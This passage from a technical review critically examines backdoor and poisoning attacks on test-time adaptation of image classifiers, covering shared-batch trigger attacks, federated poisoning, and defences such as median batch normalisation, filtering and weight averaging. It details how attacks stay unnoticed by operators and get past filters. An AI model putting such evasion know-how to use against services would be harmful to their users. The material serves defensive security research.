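Here $u$ is the unit vector pointing from the direction of $a$ towards the direction of $c$, $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and $\kappa$ is a constant. With $\lambda=0$, the allowed region is a ball around $a$. As the gradients diverge, $\lambda$ grows and the ball flattens into an ellipsoid, which leaves less room to move towards the stealth gradient.

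Suppose the gradients are equally long and at right angles. The ball gives $d=a+0.5c$. With $\kappa=10$, the ellipsoid gives about $1.31a+0.37c$, which leans much more towards the attack. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the ball halves the attack step, while the ellipsoid shortens it by only about 11%.

Nguyen and Nguyen used $\kappa=10$ for the two CIFAR sets but $\kappa=0.01$ for ImageNet-C, the test set where the attack did best. With $\kappa=0.01$, $\lambda$ can't exceed 0.02 and the region shrinks by at most 1% in any direction, so the update that distinguishes their method is practically the same as the simpler ball version.

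They also prove that a step in this direction lowers the attack loss. If that loss is smooth with constant $L$, and $\gamma<1$, then a suitable step size guarantees

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\delta^+)\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\delta)-\frac{(1-\gamma\xi)^2}{2L(1+\gamma\xi)^2}\|a\|^2,\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}\le\xi\le 1.$$

The ball corresponds to $\xi=1$, and a smaller $\xi$ gives a larger guaranteed decrease. The ellipsoid's guarantee is therefore never worse than the ball's, but it may not be much better. In the right-angle example, $\xi$ is about 0.96 and the guaranteed decrease is 11% larger than for the ball.

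The theorem covers a step without clipping, but the algorithm then clips the perturbations back into the pixel budget, which can undo the guarantee. If the attack gradient mainly concerns one pixel that has already reached its limit, and the stealth gradient concerns another, the clipped step moves only the second pixel. That may not help the attack and could even raise its loss. The experiments also use a fixed step size of 0.008 instead of the one in the theorem, and estimate the gradients from a single random batch in each round. The paper's conclusion refers to guarantees of "monotonic attack improvement", which is too strong for the algorithm used in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't show that the stealth loss falls, or that success in rehearsal carries over to real victims.

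### Results

Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, a 2024 method that also adapts the scales and shifts of batch normalisation. In each batch of 200, the attacker supplied 100 inputs, and nine of the other users' 100 inputs carried the trigger. The CIFAR experiments used a ResNet-32 and averaged results over all 15 corruptions and five severities. The ImageNet-C experiments used a ResNet-50 at the middle severity. ASR here is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that received the target label.

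Across the five methods and both triggers, success ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, from 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and from 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. The results for TENT were:

| Test set | Trigger | ASR, no attack → attack | Accuracy on unmarked inputs, no attack → attack | Accuracy without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | SIG | 2.85 → 89.59% | 74.30 → 42.91% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 2.77 → 79.28% | 74.54 → 50.65% | 20.54% |
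| CIFAR-100-C | SIG | 0.07 → 66.93% | 45.49 → 27.10% | 11.08% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 0.87 → 88.04% | 45.81 → 24.65% | 11.08% |
| ImageNet-C | SIG | 0.00 → 96.79% | 49.05 → 30.98% | 37.50% |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | 0.11 → 92.29% | 49.03 → 20.77% | 37.50% |

On ImageNet-C, the service classified unmarked inputs less accurately under attack than it would have without adapting. On the CIFAR sets, adaptation still helped under attack, but only compared with a remarkably weak starting model. Before adaptation, that model classified 21% of CIFAR-10-C correctly over all severities, while the unadapted network in Su and colleagues' experiments classified about 56% correctly at the highest severity.

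On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the ResNet-32 with a ResNet-50 reduced the attack's success rate to between 41% and 76% for SIG and between 37% and 73% for the patch. The headline range of 79% to 96% therefore applies only to the smaller network. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, badly corrupted inputs were easier to attack. Against TENT with the SIG trigger, success on CIFAR-100-C rose from 55% at the lowest corruption severity to 77% at the highest.

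### What an operator could notice

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the standard measures of a backdoor as the success rate on triggered inputs and the accuracy on clean ones. This attack is far from stealthy by the second measure. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that an operator can't measure accuracy on unlabelled traffic and could attribute a drop to naturally difficult pictures. They therefore judge stealth by the distribution of predicted labels.

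The measured shift is small enough that the victims alone might account for it. If about 90% of the nine marked inputs in a batch of 200 receive the target label, and all other predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, that label's share rises from 10% to nearly 14%. This matches a KL divergence of about 0.006, if the measurement covers the whole batch. The other users' errors seem to mostly cancel out in the class counts.

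Checking the model's confidence wouldn't expose the attacker's images either. The model's predictions for them had even lower entropy than its predictions for benign inputs, so the filters in EATA and SAR, which skip inputs the model is uncertain about, don't remove them. The defences that Nguyen and Nguyen tried weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

An operator can still measure accuracy with pictures whose labels they know, but they would have to slip those pictures into live batches. Testing a separate copy of the model would reveal the damage from TePA but could miss much of this attack, which works mainly within the shared batch. With TENT and the SIG trigger on CIFAR-10-C, 100 labelled pictures would produce about 26 errors in normal operation and about 57 under attack. Even a few pictures per batch would soon reveal a difference that large, though the operator would need to rule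 out harder traffic, which could also raise the error rate.

Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that a large loss of accuracy could reveal the attack. They do not test it against more sophisticated monitoring, such as looking for drift over time or checking whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the picture. Their evidence therefore shows stealth only against an operator who watches nothing beyond simple statistics of the model's outputs.

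### How much the new update contributes

An ablation on CIFAR-10-C with the SIG trigger compares several ways of combining the losses. The figures below are averages over TENT, RPL, EATA and DeYO. PCGrad and CAGrad are standard techniques for reconciling conflicting gradients.

| How the attacker combines the losses | ASR | Accuracy on unmarked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.97% | 74.06% |
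| Attack loss only | 99.44% | 30.60% |
| Simple sum | 49.29% | 63.58% |
| PCGrad | 35.67% | 61.41% |
| CAGrad | 50.25% | 59.01% |
| Attack-first, ball | 85.02% | 47.47% |
| Attack-first, ellipsoid (full method) | 91.03% | 41.78% |

Keeping the step close to the attack gradient makes the biggest difference. Replacing the ball with the ellipsoid raises the attack's success rate by six points but lowers other users' accuracy by nearly six, while the label distribution stays about as close to normal as before. The ellipsoid thus mainly moves the attack towards higher success along the same trade-off.

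It's also unclear how much of this an attacker could get by giving the stealth loss a smaller weight in the sum. The ablation includes the simple sum and the attack loss alone, but no weights in between. An attacker who switched at random between those two versions to reach 91% success would leave accuracy on unmarked inputs at about 36%, about six points below the full method. A well-chosen weight might close some of that gap.

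The comparison with earlier attacks is less informative, because neither FCA nor Su and colleagues' attack was designed for triggers. The original versions ignored the mark, and with the SIG trigger on CIFAR-10-C they gave the target label to less than 9% of marked inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore put the older loss functions into their own rehearsal procedure. Against TENT, this raised FCA's success from 6.67% to 54.80% on CIFAR-10-C and from zero to 92.08% on ImageNet-C, where the full method reached 96.79%. Most of the gain on ImageNet-C thus came from rehearsing with marked pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, both adapted attacks also preserved more accuracy on unmarked inputs than the new attack did, averaging about 51% against 44%, although their shifts in the label counts were easier to see.

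### How much of the batch the attacker needs

The headline results assume that the attacker fills half of the victim's batch. Success drops quickly with a smaller share, but so does the damage to everyone else. For the SIG trigger on CIFAR-10-C:

| Attacker's share of the batch | ASR, TENT | ASR, range over the five methods | Accuracy on unmarked inputs, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.59% | 90–96% | 42.91% |
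| 40% | 60.90% | 61–74% | 65.39% |
| 30% | 34.15% | 34–43% | 72.09% |
| 20% | 14.51% | 15–17% | 75.66% |

With a 30% share, the attack lowered accuracy on unmarked inputs by only about two points and still misdirected about a third of marked ones. This comes much closer to sparing other users. One success in three would be enough for some attackers, for instance if a marked sign passes in front of many cameras or the attacker can submit marked content repeatedly.

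A smaller pixel budget had a similar effect. At 4/255, the attack on TENT succeeded 55.59% of the time and left accuracy on unmarked inputs at 65.34%. The most successful version of the attack is therefore quite different from the least noticeable one. The abstract's claims of high success and normal-looking behaviour are easiest to reconcile if only the label counts matter.

An attacker who can't see the victim's picture succeeds much less often. Wu and colleagues' attacker, who could see it, used 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 and forced a chosen label on a chosen CIFAR-10-C picture in more than 80% of trials. In the trigger attack, the same 20% share of malicious images succeeded on only about 15% of marked pictures. The comparison is rough because the networks and pixel limits also differed.

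Nguyen and Nguyen list the need to share a batch as a limitation, and suggest that an attacker might need good timing, influence over how the service schedules requests, or a flood of queries. Timing is harder with some triggers. Someone who leaves a sticker on a road sign doesn't know when a camera will photograph it, so they would have to supply a large share of the traffic continuously. Random batching would rarely make up for a smaller share. An attacker with 30% of all traffic would fill 40% or more of a batch of 200 only about once in 600 batches. Someone who wears the trigger past a camera, or uploads marked content to a site that classifies it immediately, knows much better when to send a burst of queries.

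The number of victims per batch seems to matter less. When marked inputs made up 6% of other users' traffic instead of 15%, success against TENT fell only from 91% to 87%. A real batch might contain just one marked input, fewer than in any of these tests, but the small drop suggests the attack could still work.

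## Making adaptation on mixed batches harder to poison

A service can try to resist these attacks while still processing its customers' inputs together. Some of the defences below limit how much any one input can change the batch statistics, and others limit how much it can change the update to the weights. A defence that protects one may do nothing against an attack through the other, so it matters which attacks each defence has been tested against.

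### Replacing the mean with the median

Wu and colleagues' attack works largely because batch normalisation relies on averages, which a few extreme values can move a long way. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, propose centring each channel on its median, the middle value, instead. For activations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ in one channel, median batch normalisation computes

$$\eta=\mathrm{median}(z_1,\dots,z_n),\qquad \rho^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\eta)^2,\qquad \hat z_i=\frac{z_i-\eta}{\sqrt{\rho^2+\epsilon}},$$

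and then applies the learned scale and shift as usual. It needs no retraining, and an operator can use it with any adaptation method that recomputes batch statistics.

In the earlier four-image example, the attack left the batch with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean is 4, so the victim's 3 falls below the centre. The median is 2.5, so the victim stays above it. If the attacker sent 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 251.5 and the median would still be 2.5. (The paper's formal definition of the median always picks a member of the set and would give 3 here, which puts the victim exactly at the centre. In a real channel with thousands of activations, the difference hardly matters.)

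Park and colleagues prove more generally that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

Even with that limit, an attacker may still be able to move the median somewhat. They move it most by putting all their activations on one side of it. If the benign activations follow a bell curve, an attacker with 5% of the batch can move the median by 0.07 standard deviations, one with 20% by 0.32, and one with 40% by almost a full standard deviation.

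The theorem also covers only the centre. The spread $\rho^2$ is still a mean, and it is never smaller than the ordinary variance, because

$$\rho^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-\eta)^2.$$

An outlier therefore inflates $\rho$ at least as much as it inflates the ordinary standard deviation. In the example, $\rho$ is 3.84 and the standard deviation is 3.54, and the victim's normalised activation drops from +1.41 to +0.13. The median keeps the activation positive, so a rectifier would let it through, but most of the signal is lost. An attacker who sent a value of 1,000 would reduce it to 0.001.

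Park and colleagues also considered a more robust measure of spread, the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, but rejected it because it lowered accuracy too much. The table compares the three versions on a service that only recomputes its statistics, at the highest corruption severity. The attack is Wu and colleagues' white-box attack with no limit on pixel changes, in which the attacker supplies 40 of the 200 images in a batch for the CIFAR sets and 20 for ImageNet-C. ASR is the share of attempts in which the chosen image received the chosen wrong label.

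| Test set | Normalisation | Error, no attack | ASR, targeted attack | Error on benign inputs, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 14.92% | 83.91% | 31.02% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 15.19% | 19.16% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median and MAD | 18.40% | 2.93% | 23.46% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ordinary | 40.08% | 91.78% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 40.77% | 2.80% | 48.55% |
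| CIFAR-100-C | Median and MAD | 46.13% | 0.13% | 53.41% |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 66.62% | 97.78% | 81.46% |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.55% | 0.36% | 69.74% |
| ImageNet-C | Median and MAD | 85.08% | 0.27% | 84.99% |

MedBN lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on the CIFAR sets and by about three on ImageNet-C, and it nearly eliminates the targeted attack on two of the three test sets. The MAD version is a much worse option. Its error on ImageNet-C is 85%, slightly higher than the 82% that Su and colleagues measured for an unadapted network of the same type, so an operator would do better not to adapt at all.

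The defence was weakest on CIFAR-10-C, where the attack still succeeded 19% of the time. By comparison, a randomly chosen wrong label would come up less than 2% of the time if the model's ordinary errors were spread evenly over all nine. The success rate also grew with the attacker's share, reaching 38.27% when 80 of 200 images were malicious. Small batches weakened the defence too, even with the malicious share held at about 20%. In batches of 16, the success rate rose to 29.14% on CIFAR-10-C and from 2.80% to 12.65% on CIFAR-100-C.

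MedBN worked about as well with methods that also update the model's weights. With TENT on CIFAR-10-C, it cut the targeted attack's success rate from 72.36% to 18.36%, and attacking every batch instead of just one succeeded at most 18.80% of the time. Park and colleagues also tested it on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, with one malicious image in each batch of three. The attacker could force a chosen label on a chosen pixel in 69.17% of attempts with ordinary normalisation and in none with MedBN.

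### Relying more on the original model

Wu and colleagues had already tried three countermeasures of their own, all of which rely on something the attacker can't change after deployment.

The first is to start from an *adversarially trained* model, one whose training included images perturbed to fool it. Wu and colleagues suspect that such images also shift the batch statistics during training, so the model learns to tolerate those shifts. They tested two publicly available models of this kind on ImageNet-C. With eight malicious images in a batch of 200, the success rate of the targeted attack fell by about 80%. With 32, it was back above 70%, so the attacker can still succeed but needs several times as many images.

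Wu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models kept their accuracy on corrupted pictures and still benefited from recomputed statistics. Park and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that adversarial training lowers accuracy and that an operator who adapts a model usually can't retrain it. The loss of accuracy may depend on the traffic, since a model can do well on corrupted pictures and still lose accuracy on clean ones. The objection about retraining is weak if someone else has already published a suitable model.

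The second countermeasure blends the batch statistics, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$, with the fixed ones from training, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$:

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_s+(1-\tau)\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma_s^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_t^2.$$

At $\tau=1$ the service uses only the training statistics, and at $\tau=0$ it uses only the batch statistics. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C held up until $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. At 0.6, with an adversarially trained model and 20 malicious images, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time.

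Suppose the training statistics in the four-image example are a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. With $\tau=0.6$, the attacked batch gets a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 2.3, and the victim's activation is +0.09. As with MedBN, the activation stays positive but loses most of its size. Blending also doesn't limit how far an attacker can shift the mean. It multiplies the shift by 0.4, so an attacker who could produce activations 2.5 times as far from the rest would cancel the benefit.

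The third countermeasure uses only training statistics in the last few normalisation layers and blended statistics in the rest. Wu and colleagues chose this because the attack shifts the statistics most in the last layers, where small early changes have built up. With eight layers fixed this way and 20 malicious images, the attack's success against an ordinary model fell by about 40%. Fixing as many as 16 layers lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

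Wu and colleagues combined both changes to the statistics and cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 50% for an ordinary model and 40% for an adversarially trained one, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Twenty malicious images had succeeded every time against the undefended ordinary model, so roughly half of the attempts still worked against the defended one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could overcome the defence with more images.

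Park and colleagues later tested a defence of this type at the highest corruption severity. The targeted attack succeeded in 34% of attempts on CIFAR-10-C, 17% on CIFAR-100-C and 32% on ImageNet-C, more often than against MedBN on all three. Their results also suggest that blending does more harm when the pictures are badly corrupted. Under the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10-C, blending reduced the error on pictures with altered brightness from 20.82% to 13.61%, but raised it on pictures with Gaussian noise from 35.74% to 38.78%. The training statistics probably fit noisy pictures poorly, which is why the service would want to adapt to them.

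The service can also use a running average, which starts from the training statistics and moves a little towards each new batch. In Park and colleagues' version, the new batch has a weight of 20% and the previous average 80%. Even with ordinary means, this cut the targeted attack's success rate to 18.18% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below MedBN's figure, and to 11.02% on ImageNet-C. But a malicious batch also influences the batches after it. It supplies 20% of the statistics used for its own inputs, 16% of those for the next batch, and about 13% of those for the one after that. If the service previously kept nothing from one batch to the next, adding a running average could let an attacker affect people who never shared a batch with them.

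### Filtering and slowing the update

Robust statistics don't protect the update to the weights, which is the route that Su and colleagues' poison appears to take. To test defences of it, they started from plain entropy minimisation, as in TENT, and added up to four safeguards:

- *Entropy filtering* leaves out of the update any input whose prediction has an entropy above $0.05\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 0.115, so the model has to be roughly 98% sure of its answer.
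- *Augmentation* makes randomly altered copies of each input and trains the model to give them the same prediction as the original.
- *Slow weight averaging* guides the live model's training with a slow-moving teacher like CoTTA's. At each step the teacher's average keeps 99.9% of its old value.
- *Random restoration* resets each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% per step.

The table gives the error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C inputs when the attacker sends half the traffic. The unadapted model's error was 43.81%.

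| Safeguards added to entropy minimisation | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Filtering | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Filtering and augmentation | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Filtering, augmentation and averaging | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| All four | 20.41% | 20.30% |
| Restoration alone | 29.68% | 50.68% |

Filtering halved the error under the high-entropy attack, because that attack relies on inputs the model is unsure about. It helped much less against the low-entropy attack, which Su and colleagues designed to get past such filters. Augmentation then made the biggest difference, which they suggest is because it moves a poisoned image away from the precise pattern of pixels that fools the model. Averaging improved results by nearly four more points against the low-entropy attack but by almost nothing against the high-entropy attack, where little damage remained.

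Restoration was useful alone but added nothing to the other three. If each weight has a 1% chance of being reset at each step, a changed weight has an even chance of lasting about 69 steps. An attacker who sends every other batch therefore has plenty of time to renew the damage.

With the first three safeguards, the error under either attack was close to the 19.72% that TENT makes with no attacker. The attacks may still have done some harm, because the safeguards may also improve accuracy in normal operation. CoTTA, which combines augmentation, averaging and restoration, had an error of 16.46% without an attack. If the defended model would have done equally well, the attacks raised its error by three or four points. The ablation reports no errors for the defended versions without an attack, so it can't confirm this. CoTTA's figure suggests that these safeguards needn't reduce accuracy, though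 every augmented copy requires another pass through the network.

Augmentation worked against Su and colleagues' attack, but Hoang and colleagues found that stronger augmentation made their own attack more damaging, probably because the two attacks use different kinds of images. Su and colleagues' attacker adds finely tuned noise, which a crop or a change of colour can disrupt. Hoang and colleagues' attacker submits unaltered pictures that the model already gets wrong. It usually gets the altered copies wrong too, which spreads the mistake further. An operator who adopts augmentation to stop the first attack could therefore make the second one easier.

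Averaging has a similar limitation, because it mainly delays the damage. If an attacker keeps the live model in a damaged state, the teacher moves halfway towards that state in about 700 steps. On a service that updates once per batch and handles 10,000 images a second in batches of 200, that takes about 14 seconds. The operator can average more slowly, but the model will also take longer to adapt to fog.

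### Why the trigger attack got through

Nguyen and Nguyen tested their trigger attack against filtering, MedBN and CoTTA. None of these stopped it, though for different reasons.

Filtering failed most clearly. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack did slightly better against EATA and SAR, which filter, than against TENT, which doesn't. Nguyen and Nguyen say the attacker's images have such low entropy because the attack minimises uncertainty to reach its target. This explains the low entropy only partly, because their attack loss is computed on the marked images, not the attacker's own.

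Park and colleagues found the same pattern with Wu and colleagues' attack. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch and still made up at least 15% of the inputs that passed two such filters. The malicious images also produced small gradients, so they largely avoided SAR's other safeguard, which protects against large and noisy updates.

A stricter filter might not help much either. EATA runs the whole batch through the network before selecting which inputs to learn from, so even the images it skips affect the batch statistics. This attack works mainly through those statistics, so its images don't need to pass the filter.

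MedBN lowered the attack's success only to about 80%. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute MedBN's earlier results largely to *gradient masking*, where a defence hides the direction in which an attacker should move without removing the weakness. The median depends only on the middle value, so a tiny change to any other activation does not affect it. The gradient for those other activations is therefore zero, which gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker instead prepares the images on the initial model with ordinary batch normalisation, where the gradients are informative, and the images still work when the service uses medians.

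This casts some doubt on Park and colleagues' figures, because their attacker searched for malicious images on a model that already used the median. The search still had some gradient to follow, since the spread is still calculated as a mean. But a low success rate in such a test could mean either that no effective images exist or that the search failed to find them.

However, gradient masking may not be the main reason here. The trigger attack can work by shrinking the spread instead of moving the centre, and MedBN doesn't protect against that. In the earlier example, filling half the batch with zeros cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.71 and raised a marked picture's activation from 3 to 4.2. The median of that batch is still 0 and $\rho$ is also 0.71, so MedBN gives the same 4.2. The MAD version could do worse, because a large group of values at the centre shrinks the median distance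 more than it shrinks the standard deviation.

The attacker's share of the batch also matters. In Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiments, the attacker supplies half of each batch, while Park and colleagues' theorem covers only attackers who supply less than half. If the test against MedBN also used half, the theorem did not apply, and MedBN could still work well against an attacker who supplies 5% or 10% of a batch.

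CoTTA did much better until Nguyen and Nguyen augmented the attacker's images, which raised success from about 13% to just over 41% with either trigger. Without an attack, about 3% of marked pictures received the target label. They explain the increase by the brittleness of ordinary adversarial noise, which pushes the weights in a different direction each time, so its effects cancel out in the slow average. Noise that survives blurring and cropping pushes more consistently, so its effects add up. This is plausible, but the attack mostly works through batch statistics, and CoTTA also runs altered copies of its inputs through the network. Sturdier noise would have more effect on the statistics of those copies too. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

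Even then, the attack was only about half as successful against CoTTA as against TENT, so the defence still helped. But an attacker who included the teacher and its augmentations in the rehearsal might well do better.

### Lower success rates and guarantees

A measured success rate applies to one attack, with one method of searching for images and one share of the batch. A better attack could succeed more often, so researchers test defences with *adaptive* attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as the standard one, since the attacker can always ignore what they know.

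Park and colleagues' adaptive attack fails this check. It adds a penalty that keeps the median of the malicious activations close to the benign median. Against TENT with MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded 7.47% of the time, compared with 18.36% for the standard attack. Against ordinary normalisation, the rates were 31.87% and 72.36%. The penalty evidently hindered the attacker, perhaps because MedBN doesn't screen for outliers, so disguising the malicious activations brings no benefit. The test therefore provides little evidence of how MedBN would fare against an attacker who exploited its actual weakness, the spread.

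A low success rate also protects the victim less if the attacker can try again. At 19.16% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. This matters for a camera that photographs the same sign all day, but not for a picture the victim sends only once.

None of these defences provides isolation. In the four-image example, changing the attacker's activation from 2 to 10 still moves the median from 2 to 2.5. A guarantee weaker than isolation would limit how far the output can move, and the theorem about the median is a first step towards one.

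If an attacker controls 10% of the batch and the benign activations follow a bell curve, MedBN limits the shift in the centre to 0.14 and the shrinkage of the spread to about 5%, but the spread can grow without limit. A victim's normalised activation that should be 2 is therefore only guaranteed to lie between 0 and about 2.3. With the MAD version, rescaled to the same units, the range would be roughly 1.6 to 2.5. That limit is useful, but Park and colleagues rejected the MAD version because it reduced accuracy.

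Even this would cover only one channel in one layer. The next layer receives activations that the attacker has already shifted for every input in the batch, so the possible range generally widens from layer to layer. For Wu and colleagues' ResNet-26, guaranteeing the predicted label would require tracking the range through all 28 normalisation layers and showing that the correct class still scores highest. If the service also updates its weights, the guarantee would need a similar limit on every update, including those from earlier batches.

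## Separate batches with pooled updates: federated adaptation and products retrained on user traffic

An operator could instead run each customer's inputs through the model separately, so that nobody else's images affect their batch statistics. But the customers still aren't isolated if the service later combines the updates learned from each customer's data, because the combined weights are carried-over state that an attacker can help to shape. Federated systems combine updates by design, and at least one company has described retraining its products on their users' behaviour every few hours.

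### How an update spreads in a federated system

*Federated learning* trains one model across many devices or organisations, called clients, without collecting their data in one place. *FedPoisonTTP*, published in November 2025, studies a version in which the clients also adapt at test time. In round $t$, a server sends the current model $\theta^t$ to a set of clients. Each client adapts its copy to its own unlabelled pictures, for instance with TENT, and sends back the change in its weights, $\Delta\theta_i$. The server averages these changes and adds the result to the weights it sent out:

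$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_i w_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $w_i$ is client $i$'s share of all the images in that round and $\eta$ is a step size. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

Suppose ten clients contribute equally and $\eta=1$. Five honest clients each raise one of the model's shift parameters by 0.01, and five compromised clients each lower it by 0.03. The average change is −0.01, so the honest clients start the next round with a parameter that has moved the wrong way, even though the two groups never exchanged images.

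### What a compromised client does

The attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* controls one client's inputs and local adaptation. They can't see other clients' images or individual updates, and the server may not select their client in every round. To avoid detection, they make only small changes to each image, keep the mix of labels balanced and limit the size of their update.

They do see the shared model's weights, because federated learning keeps the clients' data private but gives every client a fresh copy of the model to adapt in each round. The paper calls the attack grey-box, but in this respect its attacker knows more than the one in Su and colleagues' work, who had only the initial weights and the service's outputs.

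A compromised client could make up a harmful update, which is a well-known problem in federated learning. In this attack, the client instead runs the normal adaptation on poisoned images, which should make its update look more ordinary than a made-up one.

To choose those images, the attacker needs to predict the model that the server will send out next. They estimate the other clients' contribution from the last $k$ changes to the shared model, minus an estimate $\hat\Delta_a$ of their own past contribution, and then add the update $\Delta\theta_a$ that they are considering:

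$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t}(\theta^j-\theta^{j-1})-\hat\Delta_a+\Delta\theta_a\right)$$

The sum is the difference between the newest and oldest of these models, so the estimate assumes that the shared model keeps drifting at its recent average rate. As printed, the formula also gives the attacker's new update full weight, although the server would average it with everyone else's. When the real model arrives, the attacker can correct these errors by adjusting the surrogate until its predictions on the attacker's own clean images match the real model's.

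The attacker then searches for images that would most harm the predicted model, using Su and colleagues' high-entropy and low-entropy losses and a similar feature constraint. The paper also proposes a loss that pushes the channel statistics in a chosen direction, but reports no separate results for it.

### How much of the damage comes from pooling

The experiments used ten clients with batches of 100 images at the highest corruption severity. Five of the clients were malicious, although the threat model describes a single attacker. Each malicious client poisoned half of its images, so a quarter of all images were poisoned. The table shows the average accuracy of all clients without an attack and the accuracy of the honest clients under attack.

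| Adaptation | Updates pooled? | CIFAR-10-C, no attack → attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.51 → 56.66% | 54.28 → 53.24% |
| TENT | No | 81.08 → 80.97% | 68.59 → 67.18% |
| TENT | Yes, FedAvg | 81.19 → 77.95% | 68.13 → 55.15% |
| CoTTA | No | 81.78 → 78.45% | 66.24 → 61.73% |
| CoTTA | Yes, FedAvg | 81.61 → 74.82% | 65.94 → 50.67% |

With TENT, honest clients lost almost no accuracy to the attack when each client kept its own updates. When the server pooled the updates, honest clients lost about 3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13 on CIFAR-100-C, where the loss cancelled nearly all the benefit of adapting.

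The results for CoTTA are harder to interpret because honest clients lost 3 to 5 points even without pooling, when the attackers could not reach them. Some of that loss could be because the two figures cover different sets of clients, but the result for the model without adaptation changed by only about a point. *FedPoisonTTP* concludes that CoTTA loses more accuracy than TENT because it updates more parameters. Subtracting the losses without pooling, however, leaves similar losses from pooling for the two methods: 3.5 points for CoTTA and 3.1 for TENT on CIFAR-10-C, and 10.8 and 11.6 on CIFAR-100-C.

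Pooling also benefited the clients very little. Without an attack, pooling raised TENT's accuracy by 0.11 points on CIFAR-10-C and lowered it by 0.46 points on CIFAR-100-C. Each client processed about 15,000 images, which may have been enough to adapt alone. Clients with less data, or with data that changes more, might benefit more from pooling.

Three other ways of combining the updates gave nearly the same results as FedAvg. None is a robust rule designed to limit malicious clients, such as taking a median of the updates. The paper says the attack is difficult for basic defences to detect, but it doesn't report testing any such defences.

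The results also provide little evidence about a lone attacker. One of ten equal clients supplies 10% of the average, and one of 10,000 supplies 0.01%. Because the size of an update is limited, an attacker on a large network would probably need to control many clients, or one that contributes a very large share of the images.

### White-box and grey-box results

The white-box attacker in these tests sees the live weights and the other clients' images. The next table gives the honest clients' accuracy with TENT and FedAvg. Without an attack, their accuracy was 81.19% on CIFAR-10-C and 68.13% on CIFAR-100-C.

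| Poison | CIFAR-10-C, white-box | CIFAR-10-C, grey-box | CIFAR-100-C, white-box | CIFAR-100-C, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy | 77.44% | 77.47% | 58.60% | 58.30% |
| High-entropy, feature constraint | 77.41% | 77.95% | 54.58% | 55.15% |
| Low-entropy | 80.81% | 80.84% | 66.63% | 66.80% |
| Low-entropy, feature constraint | 80.19% | 80.40% | 66.92% | 67.29% |
| Cong and colleagues' attack | 80.85% | 78.99% | 56.35% | 56.86% |
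| Wu and colleagues' attack | 81.06% | 81.03% | 65.91% | 65.91% |

The differences between white-box and grey-box attacks are mostly below 0.6 points, and the largest is for Cong and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10-C, where the grey-box version is stronger. *FedPoisonTTP* nevertheless describes white-box attacks as consistently stronger. White-box access probably adds little because the grey-box attacker already gets the shared weights in every round.

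The choice of poison matters much more. Wu and colleagues' attack, which reliably forced chosen labels within a shared batch, barely affected the honest clients on CIFAR-10-C because it relies on batch statistics, which stay on the attacker's own client. High-entropy poison did the most harm to TENT overall, as in Su and colleagues' tests. Adding the feature constraint made this poison clearly more harmful to honest clients only on CIFAR-100-C, although the paper reports a more general improvement.

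### Aggregating more often

The paper also reports that more frequent aggregation makes the attack more damaging. Cutting the batch size from 200 to 10 for the same total number of images raised the number of rounds from 75 to 1,500. Accuracy on all unpoisoned images, including the malicious clients' own, fell from 78.17% to 71.05% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.47% to 47.01% on CIFAR-100-C.

This doesn't isolate the effect of aggregation, because very small batches can harm adaptation even without an attacker. The paper's other explanation, that large batches dilute the poison, doesn't fit the set-up, since half of each malicious batch was poisoned at every size. A cleaner experiment would keep the batch size at 100 and vary how often the server combines updates, such as after every batch or every fifth batch.

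Frequent aggregation could plausibly help an attacker, because they get more chances to correct the surrogate and see the effect of each update sooner. It would also leave the operator less time to examine an update before everyone receives it.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, an AI code editor, has published unusually specific accounts of retraining models on live use. (Its new owner, SpaceX, renamed it Grok Build in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) The accounts are Cursor's own and describe how its systems worked when they were published.

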